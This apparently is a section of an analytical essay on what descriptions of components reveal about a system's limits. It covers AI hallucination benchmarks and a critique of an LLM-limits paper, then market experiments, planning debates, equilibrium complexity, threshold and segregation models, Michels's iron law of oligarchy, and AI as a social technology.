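The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing directly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes a test of factual knowledge and defines its "hallucination rate" as

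$$\frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of questions a model got wrong out of all those it did not answer correctly. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, on an earlier version of the test that included some questions later removed as too easy.

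A calibrated base model whose training text never included an admission of ignorance would guess nearly every time it did not know an answer. Both companies' models guess less often than that, and one guesses very rarely. So the theorems do not determine how often a finished product guesses, and differences in training seem to matter a great deal.

That rate can also change quickly. According to Artificial Analysis, it was 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra's predecessor. GPT-6 Astra was only modestly more accurate, so most of the improvement must have come from declining to answer, or answering only in part, rather than from giving more correct answers.

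A model can have a low guessing rate without knowing much, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had one of the lowest rates in autumn 2026, at 8%. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, came first with 1%.

A model can also have a high rate while giving few wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model was wrong on about 12% of all questions. That is about 57% of the questions it did not answer correctly, compared with 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible might still prefer Fable 5.2 to a model that declines more often.

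None of these figures contradicts the theorems. The calibration bound applies to base models, and these models have had further training. The diagonal argument requires only one error somewhere among infinitely many questions, so even a model that gave no wrong answers to the test's 3,000 questions would be compatible with it.

The scoring has also moved somewhat closer to what Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* weights accuracy on this test at 10% of the firm's overall index and avoiding wrong answers at another 5%. With those weights, a model that gets half the questions right and declines to answer the rest would raise its score by guessing on one more only if the guess had a better than 50% chance of being right.

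Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones when the firm launched the test in November 2025. Claude Fable 5.2's score on the harder version a year later implies more than six right answers for every wrong one.

### "Fundamental limits" at scale

In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) combine results like these to argue much more broadly that five problems limit what larger models can achieve: hallucination, poor use of long texts, weak reasoning, unreliable retrieval of documents, and poor coordination between text and images. They also say that failures "scale with capability".

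Their main argument about hallucination is the diagonal one, from which they conclude that errors are "pervasive rather than exceptional". This does not follow, because an infinite set of errors can have a tiny probability. Their proof that each model makes infinitely many errors also contains a mistake. It pairs question number $k$ with the model whose number is the remainder when $k$ is divided by $k+1$. That remainder is always $k$, so the proof establishes only one error per model. The result is still correct, since Xu and colleagues' version of the argument works.

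Another of their theorems uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve it in every case. Mohsin and colleagues correctly deduce that any model that always answers "yes" or "no" must be wrong infinitely often. But the theorem applies only to models that cannot answer "I don't know". A system with that option could run the given program for a million steps, answer "yes" if it stops, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would never be wrong, though it would leave many questions unanswered. They also suggest that the theorem matters when users ask whether a particular loop will finish, but many loops that programmers write are easy to analyse.

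The argument from storage matters more in practice. A model of limited size cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, such as birthdays. This limits what it can recall without help, but it doesn't have to invent the facts it lacks, because it can look them up or decline to answer.

The other four problems are less like mathematical limits. For example, Mohsin and colleagues attribute models' poor use of long texts partly to a lack of training on distant positions, and they recommend changes to training. They attribute weak reasoning to a training objective that rewards coherent text instead of logical inference. But training a model to predict the end of a proof or a sum can reward both.

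Failures do not always increase with capability, either. GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than GPT-5.6 Sol and guessed much less often. Some tiny models guess very rarely, which shows that a less capable model can guess less, but they may do so by answering hardly any questions.

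## Economics: what a description of traders says about a market

Economists often explain what a market can do by describing the people who trade in it. The textbook explanation assumes that buyers and sellers each pursue their own gain as well as they can, and concludes that goods will go to their best use. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested whether a market would therefore work badly if its traders did not reason at all.

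### Traders with zero intelligence

They used a *double auction*, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers can call out asking prices at any time. A trade happens as soon as a bid meets an asking price. In the laboratory version, the experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit is worth to them and each seller what a unit costs. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The market's *efficiency* is the total gain as a percentage of the largest possible total. The *equilibrium price* is the price at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. Vernon Smith had shown in 1962 that small groups of people who knew only their own values or costs soon traded close to that price.

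Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the idea came from a course on program trading. Students wrote programs to trade against one another and asked their teachers to enter one too. The teachers' strategy was a single line of code. A seller picked a random price between its cost and $200, the highest price allowed, and a buyer picked one between zero and its value. The program had no memory and did not learn. A market of twelve copies achieved about 99% of the possible gains, the same as a market of people. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result.

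They then compared three kinds of trader in five markets with different values and costs: the random trader just described, a random trader that could also trade at a loss, and humans. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) gives the average efficiencies.

| Market | Random, losses allowed | Random, no losses | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
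| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |

Averaged over the five markets, the random traders that avoided losses scored 98.7% and the people 97.6%.

### How the rules make up for the traders

A market loses efficiency if traders make deals at a loss, miss profitable deals, or let a unit go to someone who values it less than another buyer does. Each trader's refusal to make a loss prevents the first problem, and the rules of the auction reduce the other two.

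Suppose a seller has one unit that cost nothing, and one buyer values it at $1. If each names a single random price between zero and $1, the bid is at least as high as the asking price half the time, so the expected efficiency is 50%. If they can keep naming prices, they will eventually trade.

Now suppose that many other buyers want the same unit but value it at only $\beta$ dollars, where $\beta$ is less than 1. A lottery would almost always give it to one of them. If the highest bid wins, the best of their many random bids will be close to $\beta$. The first buyer then loses only by bidding less than $\beta$, which has probability $\beta$, and the gain that this wastes is $1-\beta$. The expected loss is

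$$\beta(1-\beta) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

Buyers seldom win the unit if they value it much less than the first buyer does. The expected efficiency is therefore at least 75%, even though no trader weighs a higher profit against a lower chance of winning. Sunder gives the same figure for a market with two rules, that traders must honour their bids and that better prices have priority. Letting sellers name prices as well raises it to 81%. Both figures are worst cases, and the five experimental markets were much more efficient.

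Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the ban on losses is not a budget constraint imposed by the market, as Gode and Sunder had described it. A market's organisers can only stop buyers from spending money they do not have. They do not know what a unit is worth to each buyer, so they cannot stop a buyer from paying more than that. Refusing to trade at a loss is therefore a small piece of rationality on the traders' part, and in market 4 it raised efficiency from 48.8% to 98.2%.

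This objection seems right to me. It refutes the claim that the traders contribute nothing to efficiency, but not the more interesting finding that they need to contribute very little. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that Leonid Hurwicz, Roy Radner and Stanley Reiter had proved something similar in 1975. If people propose trades at random, but never one that would make them worse off, then under fairly general conditions they eventually reach an allocation where no further trade could help one person without harming another.

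### Efficient trades at the wrong price

Gode and Sunder also reported that prices in their markets converged towards the equilibrium price. Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that this convergence depended on the markets Gode and Sunder had chosen.

Suppose every seller has a cost of $50, every buyer values a unit at $100, and there are more sellers than buyers. The equilibrium price is $50, because at any higher price some sellers would have unsold units and would undercut the others. Random sellers ask for anything from $50 to $200, without trying to undercut anyone, and random buyers bid anything from zero to $100. If a buyer and a seller keep naming prices until the bid is at least the asking price, then trade at the midpoint, the average price is $75. The market is still 100% efficient, because every buyer gets a unit and all units cost the same to supply.

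Cliff and Bruten calculated in advance how far the average price would be from equilibrium when supply and demand were asymmetric, and their simulations confirmed the calculation. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, explains that random traders' average price is close to equilibrium when the likely prices are spread symmetrically around it. Snashall and Cliff (2019), in *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate*, write that all five of Gode and Sunder's markets had supply and demand arranged so that the expected price was the equilibrium price. Cliff and Bruten's remedy was a trader that still bids partly at random but raises or lowers its profit margin in response to other traders' bids and deals. This simple form of learning brought the results much closer to those of human markets.

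People also sometimes miss the equilibrium price. In Smith's 1962 experiment with identical costs, they settled at a fairly stable price above it. But their prices usually settle. Gjerstad and Shachat compared typical trading periods and found that prices had a standard deviation of 1.70 with human traders and 8.53 with random ones.

*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) uses a numerical example to show why the random traders' prices appear to converge. The buyer with the highest value would pay up to 140 for a unit, and the seller with the lowest cost would accept as little as 30, so their price could be anything in between. These two are likely to trade early and leave. If the rest follow in order, the last pair has a value of 65 and a cost of 55, so their price has to be near the equilibrium of 55 to 60. Prices get closer to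 equilibrium because the traders who could have agreed on other prices have left.

Brewer and colleagues then removed this effect. Whenever someone used up a value or a cost, the experimenters immediately gave it to another participant, so supply and demand never shrank. Prices still converged among people but not among random traders.

A market can be efficient even when its traders do not reason, but their intelligence may still affect other things the market does. More skilful traders do not always improve a market. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* describes a program that waited for others to negotiate and then stepped in to take the deal. The program won a 1990 tournament, but in later experiments where successful strategies spread, the market became less efficient once most traders were using it.

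### Can planners do without market prices?

In 1920 the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that rational economic planning under socialism was impossible. The argument has three steps:

1. Under socialism the state owns the capital goods, such as machines, railways and raw materials, so nobody buys or sells them.
2. Goods that nobody buys or sells have no market price.
3. Without prices, planners cannot tell which way of making something uses up less of value.

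For example, a railway could go through a mountain or around it. The tunnel takes more explosives and labour, while the longer route takes more steel and more fuel for every journey. Engineers can list these quantities, but they cannot add tonnes of steel to hours of labour without a common measure of what each is worth in other uses.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that planners need prices only as terms on which they can trade one good for another, and that these terms do not have to come from a market. In Lange's scheme, people still choose their jobs and what to buy, but a planning board sets the prices of capital goods. Managers must take those prices as given, use the cheapest method of production, and expand output until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for. The board raises the price of a good if it runs short and lowers it if stocks pile up.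 Lange argued that markets also find prices by this kind of trial and error.

Lange's reply exposes a gap in Mises's argument, because an economy without *market* prices could still have usable ones. The reply does not show that the planning board's prices would be good.

Friedrich Hayek, who took Mises's side, accepted in 1935 that planning was not logically impossible. In 1945 he based his case against it mainly on knowledge. Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* quotes his examples of people who earn a living from "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper who fills half-empty steamers. No statistical office collects such knowledge, and much of it is out of date within days. Prices let other people act on it without having to learn it themselves. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers everywhere use less tin without needing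 to know why.

*Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* goes further and argues that some of this knowledge does not exist until someone has to choose. Most people couldn't say in general what they would pay for a can of sparkling water, but they can decide at an airport or after a five-mile walk in the heat. It concludes that no amount of computation, including artificial intelligence, can replace markets, because nobody has access to other people's minds. That does not follow, because a supermarket has no such access either but can stock its shelves by watching what customers buy, and Lange's planners could do the same. Hayek's point is stronger for production, where a manager has to discover the cheapest method and may do so only because a competitor is trying to do better.

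Hayek claimed that planners would do worse than a market, which is easier to defend than Mises's claim that they could not plan rationally at all. Hayek's claim also fits better with the fact that large companies plan extensively internally, though companies can consult outside prices.

### Planning as a calculation

Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, sets the problem of knowledge aside and asks how long the calculation would take. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had treated planning as *linear programming*, which means finding the quantities that maximise a weighted sum of outputs without using more resources than there are. With $n$ quantities to choose, $m$ constraints and a permitted error of $\epsilon$, the best guarantee that Shalizi cites for the number of steps is proportional to

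$$(m+n)^{3/2}\, n^2 \log\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

If the number of constraints grows along with the number of quantities, the running time grows like $n^{3.5}$, so a problem 1,000 times as large takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. A desktop computer in 2012 could solve a planning problem of that size in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumes one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so planners have to treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 locations, they have 12 billion quantities to set, and computing one plan would take about 1,000 years. Accepting a rougher plan hardly helps, because computing time depends only on the logarithm of the permitted error. Lange's idea of setting only the prices doesn't help either, because no known method finds the right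 prices faster than it finds the plan.

Shalizi acknowledges that the formula is an upper limit on the time needed to solve arbitrary problems of this kind, and that economic planning might have some special structure that makes it easier. In 2019 Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song lowered that limit with a method whose running time grows roughly like $n^{2.37}$. On Shalizi's other assumptions, that would reduce 1,000 years to about five months. The method relies on techniques that are too cumbersome to use in practice, but it shows that the speed of the best known algorithm is weak evidence that something cannot be done, because people may discover a faster one.

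Two of Shalizi's other points do not depend on computer speed. First, many industries have large fixed costs, as when an airline must pay for a whole flight even if it is nearly empty. Fixed costs make the problem nonlinear, and no general method solves it efficiently. Shalizi notes that they also undermine the theorems about ideal markets, so this is no reason to prefer markets. Second, someone has to choose the weights in the sum, which means deciding how many towels a nappy is worth. A company can use profit for this, but a whole society has no equally obvious measure.

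### What rational consumers do not guarantee

Lange's board follows the seemingly obvious rule of raising a price when there is a shortage and lowering it when there is a surplus. Whether this leads to equilibrium depends on how total demand responds to prices, and one might expect total demand to respond sensibly if individual consumers are rational.

Imagine a farmer who owns 30 sacks of wheat and a weaver who owns 30 rolls of cloth. The farmer always wants twice as many sacks as rolls, and the weaver always wants twice as many rolls as sacks. If a sack costs the same as a roll, the farmer ends up with 20 sacks and 10 rolls and the weaver with 10 sacks and 20 rolls, which accounts for all the wheat and cloth.

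If a sack costs two rolls, the farmer's wheat is worth 60 rolls. A bundle of two sacks and one roll costs five rolls, so the farmer can afford 12 bundles and wants 24 sacks. The weaver can afford 7.5 bundles and wants 7.5 sacks. Together they want 31.5 sacks, but there are only 30. There is a shortage of wheat even though its price is too high, because the high price has made the farmer, who wants most of the wheat, richer. The board would raise the price again and move further from equilibrium.

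In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that almost anything of this kind can happen. Let $p$ be the list of prices and $z(p)$ the list of excess demands, meaning the amount of each good that people want minus the amount available. If everyone is rational, excess demand changes smoothly enough to have no jumps, under standard assumptions about tastes, and

$$z(\lambda p) = z(p) \quad\text{for any } \lambda > 0, \qquad p \cdot z(p) = 0$$

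The first equation means that doubling every price leaves excess demand unchanged. The second, called Walras's law, holds because people spend exactly what their goods are worth. The theorem is that there are essentially no other restrictions. Over any range of prices that stays away from zero, any function that meets these conditions is exactly the excess demand of some group of rational consumers, with no more consumers than goods.

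So the rationality of consumers does not imply that a market has only one equilibrium, or that prices will move towards one. Under the standard assumptions, at least one equilibrium still exists, and at any equilibrium no reallocation could benefit one person without harming another. Further conclusions require facts about how people differ. For instance, if everyone spent an extra dollar in the same way, the population would behave like one rational consumer. Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed in 1996 that evidence can contradict the theory if economists observe individual incomes as well as prices. The theorem shows only that *some* population would behave in each strange way, and real populations may not.

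Irrational consumers can even produce a better-behaved market. In 1962 Gary Becker showed that people who choose at random among what they can afford will, on average, buy less of a good when its price rises. Suppose there are many farmers and weavers like the two above, and each picks at random among the combinations of goods that would use up their income. On average they spend half their income on wheat. When a sack costs two rolls, the average farmer wants 15 sacks and the average weaver 7.5, or 22.5 between them. There is now a surplus, so the board would move the price in the right direction by lowering it.

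### The Lucas critique

Economists can measure a market's behaviour directly instead of deriving it from a description of its members. In 1976 Robert Lucas explained why such measurements can mislead anyone who uses them to choose a policy. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the behaviour that produced the old data.

Suppose unemployment $u$ depends on how far inflation $\pi$ exceeds the inflation that people expected, $\pi^e$, with all three measured in per cent:

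$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

For years the central bank keeps inflation around 2%, with small random deviations, and people expect 2%. The data then follow the line

$$u = 6 - 0.5\,\pi$$

Someone who knew only this line would conclude that 6% inflation would reduce unemployment to 3%. If the bank raises inflation to 6%, unemployment may fall at first, but it returns to 5% once people expect that inflation, and the data follow a new line, $u = 8 - 0.5\,\pi$.

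A relationship is *invariant* under a change if it still holds after the change. Here the first equation is invariant under the new policy, but the fitted line is not, even though it described the old data perfectly. More data from the years of 2% inflation would not have revealed the problem. In the United States, inflation and unemployment were both higher on average in the 1970s than in the 1960s. The simple trade-off did not predict this, although oil prices were also partly responsible for it.

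The critique shows that a regularity may fail under a new policy, but not that it will or by how much. If people are slow to revise their expectations, the old line could remain useful for some time. An equation that an economist derived from individual behaviour may also change with policy. Lucas had argued in 1973 that surprise inflation has less effect where inflation is more erratic, so even the 0.5 in the example could change.

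### When no process could find the equilibrium quickly

A more robust kind of argument does not depend on describing the traders. In work first published in 2005 and 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou studied how hard it is to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. John Nash had already proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has one, if players may choose their moves at random.

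Daskalakis and colleagues related the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium to a puzzle about paths. In the puzzle, a vast number of points are joined into separate paths and loops, and a short program gives the neighbours of any point. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist because every path has two ends. But with $2^{100}$ points, following the path could take longer than the age of the universe, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. Problems no harder than this puzzle form a class called PPAD. Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium, even to a close approximation, is as hard as any problem in the class. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games.

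In 2006 Bruno Codenotti and colleagues showed that any two-player game can be encoded as a market of consumers who, like the farmer and the weaver, want goods in fixed proportions. Finding the market's equilibrium prices is therefore at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of the game.

The difficulty of computing an equilibrium constrains markets as well as planners. If traders always reached equilibrium quickly, a computer could simulate them and so have a fast method for every problem in PPAD. The computer scientist Kamal Jain said that if your laptop cannot find the equilibrium, neither can the market. The argument applies whether the traders are brilliant or bid at random, provided a computer could simulate them without taking vastly longer than they do.

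Most computer scientists believe that PPAD problems have no fast method of solution, but nobody has proved it. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows only that some games and markets are hard to solve. Many others are not hard. A computer can quickly solve any two-player game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and can quickly find equilibrium prices if each consumer's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the amounts they get. Real markets might be closer to these cases than to the ones in the proof.

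The theorem also concerns reaching an equilibrium, but a market can do well without reaching one. In the example with identical costs, random traders achieve all the possible gains without ever finding the equilibrium price.

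## Sociology: what members and rules say about a group

People in a crowd or a neighbourhood react to what those around them do, so a small difference between individuals can change how the whole group behaves. This makes it risky to infer what a group will do from a description of its members. Sociologists have also tried to infer a group's limits from its structure, most famously in the claim that no large organisation can stay democratic.

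### One person in a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each has a *threshold*, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That brings in the person with threshold 1, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

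If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would surely describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker.

The example depends on a very precise arrangement of thresholds, but more ordinary crowds can behave in the same way. If $F(x)$ is the share of the crowd with a threshold of $x$ or less, and $r_t$ is the share rioting at time $t$, then

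$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t)$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of the crowd. If their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are, is 12 percentage points, the riot stops at about 4% of the crowd. If it is 13 points, nearly everyone ends up rioting. Granovetter located the jump at about 12.2.

Whether a crowd riots can depend as much on chance as on its members' dispositions. Suppose each person joins a riot once a certain percentage of the crowd is rioting, and 1% of a city's people have each threshold from 0% to 99%. If crowds of 100 gather at random, about half will have at most one rioter, because they contain either nobody with a threshold of 0%, or only one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1%. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have very different histories of rioting, and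 an observer who saw only the quiet city might wrongly conclude that its people would never riot.

Real people are less rigid than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make a group less sensitive to small changes in its membership, and so more predictable. One plausible reason is that someone with a threshold of 2 will occasionally join a single rioter, so the riot can keep growing even when nobody has a threshold of 1.

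### Segregation that nobody asked for

Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, studied how two groups sort themselves into neighbourhoods. In one version he arranged 70 people in a line at random, half stars and half zeros. Each wanted at least four of their eight nearest neighbours to be of their own kind. Anyone dissatisfied moved to the nearest place that met this demand. After two rounds of moves everyone was satisfied, but 81.5% of people's neighbours were of their own kind, and 30 of the 70 had no neighbours of the other kind.

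Strictly alternating stars and zeros would also have satisfied everyone, because half of each person's neighbours would have been like them (apart from some adjustment at the ends). So the preferences were compatible with complete mixing. The segregation came from the moves, since each person who leaves or arrives changes the neighbourhood for others.

Schelling also used a board of 208 squares, about a third of them empty, where a person's neighbours were the people on the surrounding squares. The table gives the typical results.

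| What each person wants | Neighbours of their own kind after the moves |
|---|---|
| At least half like themselves | About 80% for one group and 83% for the other |
| About a third like themselves | Less than 60% |
| About a third like themselves, with one group twice as large | About 67% for the smaller group and 80% for the larger |
| Three like themselves out of eight, with no objection to the other group | Just over 75% |

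The pattern is poor evidence about people's motives. The people in the last row do not mind how many members of the other group live nearby, but they produce a pattern much like that of people who refuse to be in a minority.

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences could produce strong segregation, but not that they did so in any particular city. Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and wrote that his own subject might be ranked third in importance, behind those two. Shalizi's notes on *The Schelling Model* (2012) call the model extremely beautiful but say it has nothing to do with the origins of racial segregation in America.

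Both models make definite predictions once someone specifies how people respond to one another. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's threshold depended on her circumstances, then predicted adoption in the other five. His predictions were worse than those of standard methods, which ignored thresholds, when his estimates explained less than half of the variation in thresholds. They became far better, and many were almost exactly right, once the estimates explained slightly more than half.

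This evidence is encouraging but limited, because there were only five test villages and Granovetter warns that Dozier could not have measured some of the variables before the events he was predicting. A threshold also depends on the situation as much as on the person. If police arrive in force, joining a riot becomes more dangerous and the old thresholds may no longer apply, much as expectations change with policy in the Lucas critique.

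### The iron law of oligarchy

The sociologist Robert Michels belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907. According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), it was the first socialist party to reach a million members. The party was committed to democracy, but Michels concluded that a small group of officials controlled it. In his 1911 book *Political Parties*, he argued that the same would happen in any large organisation, a claim that became known as the iron law of oligarchy.

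Michels's *Oligarchy*, which reprints extracts from the book, begins with the size of the group. Ten thousand members cannot govern by discussion, so they have to appoint delegates. One reason is that no speaker could make so many people hear. Loudspeakers have since solved that problem, but a meeting in which each member spoke for one minute would still last almost seven days without a break.

At first, members keep their delegates under close control. Some early English unions chose them by lot or in rotation, and a league of Italian farm workers required every member's signature before its representative could negotiate over wages. But as the work becomes more complicated, it requires legal knowledge, public speaking skills and experience, so the organisation starts to employ full-time officials, who know far more about its business than the members do. Ordinary members can no longer check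 what the officials are doing, and officials who control the party's newspapers and committees can use these against rivals.

The officials also have a strong reason to stay, because those who left factory work through politics have a lot to lose in an election. Michels reports that the party's training school in Berlin had 141 students in 1910–11, of whom 40 had to go back to manual labour afterwards. He says such students tended to resent the party for it.

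Michels summed up the law as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." His premises about size and expertise are convincing, but they show only that large organisations need leaders. Whether such an organisation can be democratic depends on what counts as democracy. Michels says every system of leadership conflicts with democracy's most essential principles. If democracy means that members govern directly, his conclusion follows almost immediately, and no evidence about any party could contradict it.

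An organisation that needs leaders can still be democratic, if democracy means that members can remove their leaders and change the organisation's policy. Michels admits that a party can replace its leaders, but says this usually happens because another group of would-be leaders has become more powerful. But most democratic countries work through competition between groups of leaders, and such competition can give members a real choice.

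### The printers who voted their leaders out

Seymour Martin Lipset thought he had found an exception to the law in the International Typographical Union, which represented printers in North America. He wrote a paper on it as a student in 1943 and later studied it with Martin Trow and James Coleman in *Union Democracy* (1956). The union had two permanent political parties that competed for its offices, and its members had repeatedly voted incumbents out.

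In New York the researchers interviewed a sample of 434 ordinary members, along with union leaders. Lipset (1988) recalls that they sampled workplaces first and then the people in them, to compare men of similar backgrounds in large and small shops. Similar men behaved differently in different surroundings, which a survey of members' personal characteristics alone would not have shown.

Lipset, Trow and Coleman credited a combination of conditions, which AcaWiki's *Union democracy* sorts into six groups. They include the history of the union, the standing of its members' trade, the members' reasons for taking part, their access to political resources, the union's laws and values, and the sources of its internal divisions. Several of these conditions work directly against the process Michels described:

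- Printing was a respected and fairly well-paid trade, so an official who lost an election could return to it without a great fall in status or income.
- Printers often worked at night and spent their free time with other printers. Their clubs gave them places to discuss union business and learn political skills without depending on the leadership.
- Many local unions were older than the international organisation and guarded their independence, which gave the opposition a base.

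Lipset concluded that the iron law "was not made of iron." A single democratic union is enough to refute the claim that large organisations can *never* stay democratic, but it doesn't show much about how often they do. Muthuchidambaram (1969), in *Democracy as a Goal of Union Organization*, points out that readers often took Lipset's book to be optimistic, although its authors called its implications "almost as pessimistic" as those of Michels. They doubted that most unions could meet the conditions necessary for democracy most of the time.

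They also thought that luck played a large part. They compared the union's history to a series of dice throws in which each favourable throw loads the dice further towards another. If so, a second union with the same rules and similar members might have become an oligarchy because one early event went differently, just as one person's threshold can decide whether a crowd riots.

AcaWiki notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply beyond this union. The researchers mostly compared two factors at a time, so they could not estimate how much each condition contributed. The study therefore explains how a union could escape oligarchy, but it doesn't give a method for doing so. Michels's argument still holds as a claim about what usually happens. Muthuchidambaram treats it that way, and Jacobin's generally critical article accepts that large parties have "at least a tendency" to come under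 the control of professional officials.

### What the rules leave out

Michels studied how parties worked in practice and noticed that officials gained power without any change in the rules. An outsider who instead starts from an office's regulations may assume that the staff can do only what the regulations provide for.

The sociologist Peter Blau tested this kind of assumption in *The Dynamics of Bureaucracy* (1955) by observing people at work in two American government offices. One was a federal agency whose agents inspected firms for compliance with the law. The rules required agents to take difficult questions to their supervisor and not to one another. But the supervisor also rated their performance, and asking for help could make them look incompetent, so they consulted colleagues instead. Colleagues who gave advice gained respect in return. Blau thought this forbidden practice improved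 the agents' decisions, partly by making them more confident in their own judgement.

The other office was a state employment agency that matched job seekers with vacancies. Its managers kept statistics on each interviewer's placements, which encouraged interviewers to hide new vacancies from one another. In a section with strong competition, the more competitive interviewers filled more jobs. But a section whose members shared their vacancies did better as a whole, because someone else's client was often the right person for the job. Informal habits can therefore help or harm an office, and an outsider could not have used the rule book or the best individual records to tell which section did better.

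In a *work-to-rule* protest, workers follow the rules exactly to show how much they normally add to them. In the summer of 1968, American air traffic controllers began strictly enforcing the official minimum distances between aircraft. This caused long delays at busy airports, because controllers had been keeping traffic moving by allowing smaller gaps. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) gives the example of Paris taxi drivers who bring traffic to a halt by obeying every rule in the traffic code.

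Work-to-rule probably exaggerates how badly an organisation would run on its rules alone, since the protesters want to cause delays and choose the slowest reading of any unclear rule. Some of the rules they normally bend may also exist for good reasons, as the rules on aircraft spacing do. Still, these protests would have little effect if the written procedures fully described how the work gets done. Judging an organisation by its rules can underestimate what it can do, as in Blau's federal agency, or overestimate how well it would run if everyone merely obeyed them.

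### Are large AI models like markets and bureaucracies?

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large AI models, like social institutions such as markets and bureaucracies, condense information from many people into a simpler form that others can use. A price condenses the facts of production, official statistics condense the facts about a population, and a model condenses the text and images that people have put online. All these summaries are *lossy*, so nobody can recover all the original information from them.

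Farrell and colleagues conclude that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents", and that adding data and computing power will not change this. They describe an intelligent agent as one that perceives and acts on a changing world, revises its picture of that world as evidence comes in, and forms new goals. They also say that hallucinations are endemic because the models have no conception of truth and falsity, although developers can reduce the problem. They add that models tend to be least accurate in situations that were rare in their training data or are entirely new.

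They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not be an intelligent agent, since human brains manage it, but they wrote in March 2025 that all existing systems were very far from doing so.

Comparing models to markets and bureaucracies gives little support to a low limit on what models can do. Markets and bureaucracies are useful because they achieve things that none of their members could achieve alone. Gode and Sunder's market did well even when its traders chose prices at random. Farrell and colleagues say that social technologies go beyond the knowledge of individuals, and they expect that models could reveal patterns no human has noticed.

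Calling a summary lossy identifies a limit only if the task requires the lost information. For example, Farrell and colleagues point out that prices may leave out the harm done by carbon emissions, so a market can produce excessive emissions. In Hayek's tin example, by contrast, the price leaves out the reason for the shortage, but manufacturers do not need to know it.

Bloomberg Law's *What Markets Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens by describing a system that it then reveals to be the US stock market. The system takes in billions of data points, performs simple but opaque operations, and seems all-knowing although it lacks common sense. The description fits a language model just as well, which makes it an effective opening but a poor guide to ability. Only the language model can draft a letter, so a description that fits both cannot settle whether a system can write.

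The comparison also leaves open whether models are agents. Farrell and colleagues regard it as a mistake to think of markets and states as agents, but the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations really are agents. A company, unlike a market, can pursue a plan for years, notice that it is failing and adopt another. Even if large models resemble social institutions, we would still have to ask whether they are more like markets or companies.

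In an earlier post, *Kevin Roose's Shoggoth*, Farrell draws on the anthropologist Scott Atran to explain why people see minds in chatbots. Atran suggests that people are so quick to detect intentions that they find them where none exist, and that this is why people in every culture believe in gods. Farrell thinks the same habit leads people to treat markets and language models as conscious beings. This may well be true, but the habit would lead people to believe in such minds whether or not they existed. Farrell notes that Atran does not think his theory shows there are no gods. By the same reasoning, it cannot show that AI systems lack goals or beliefs.

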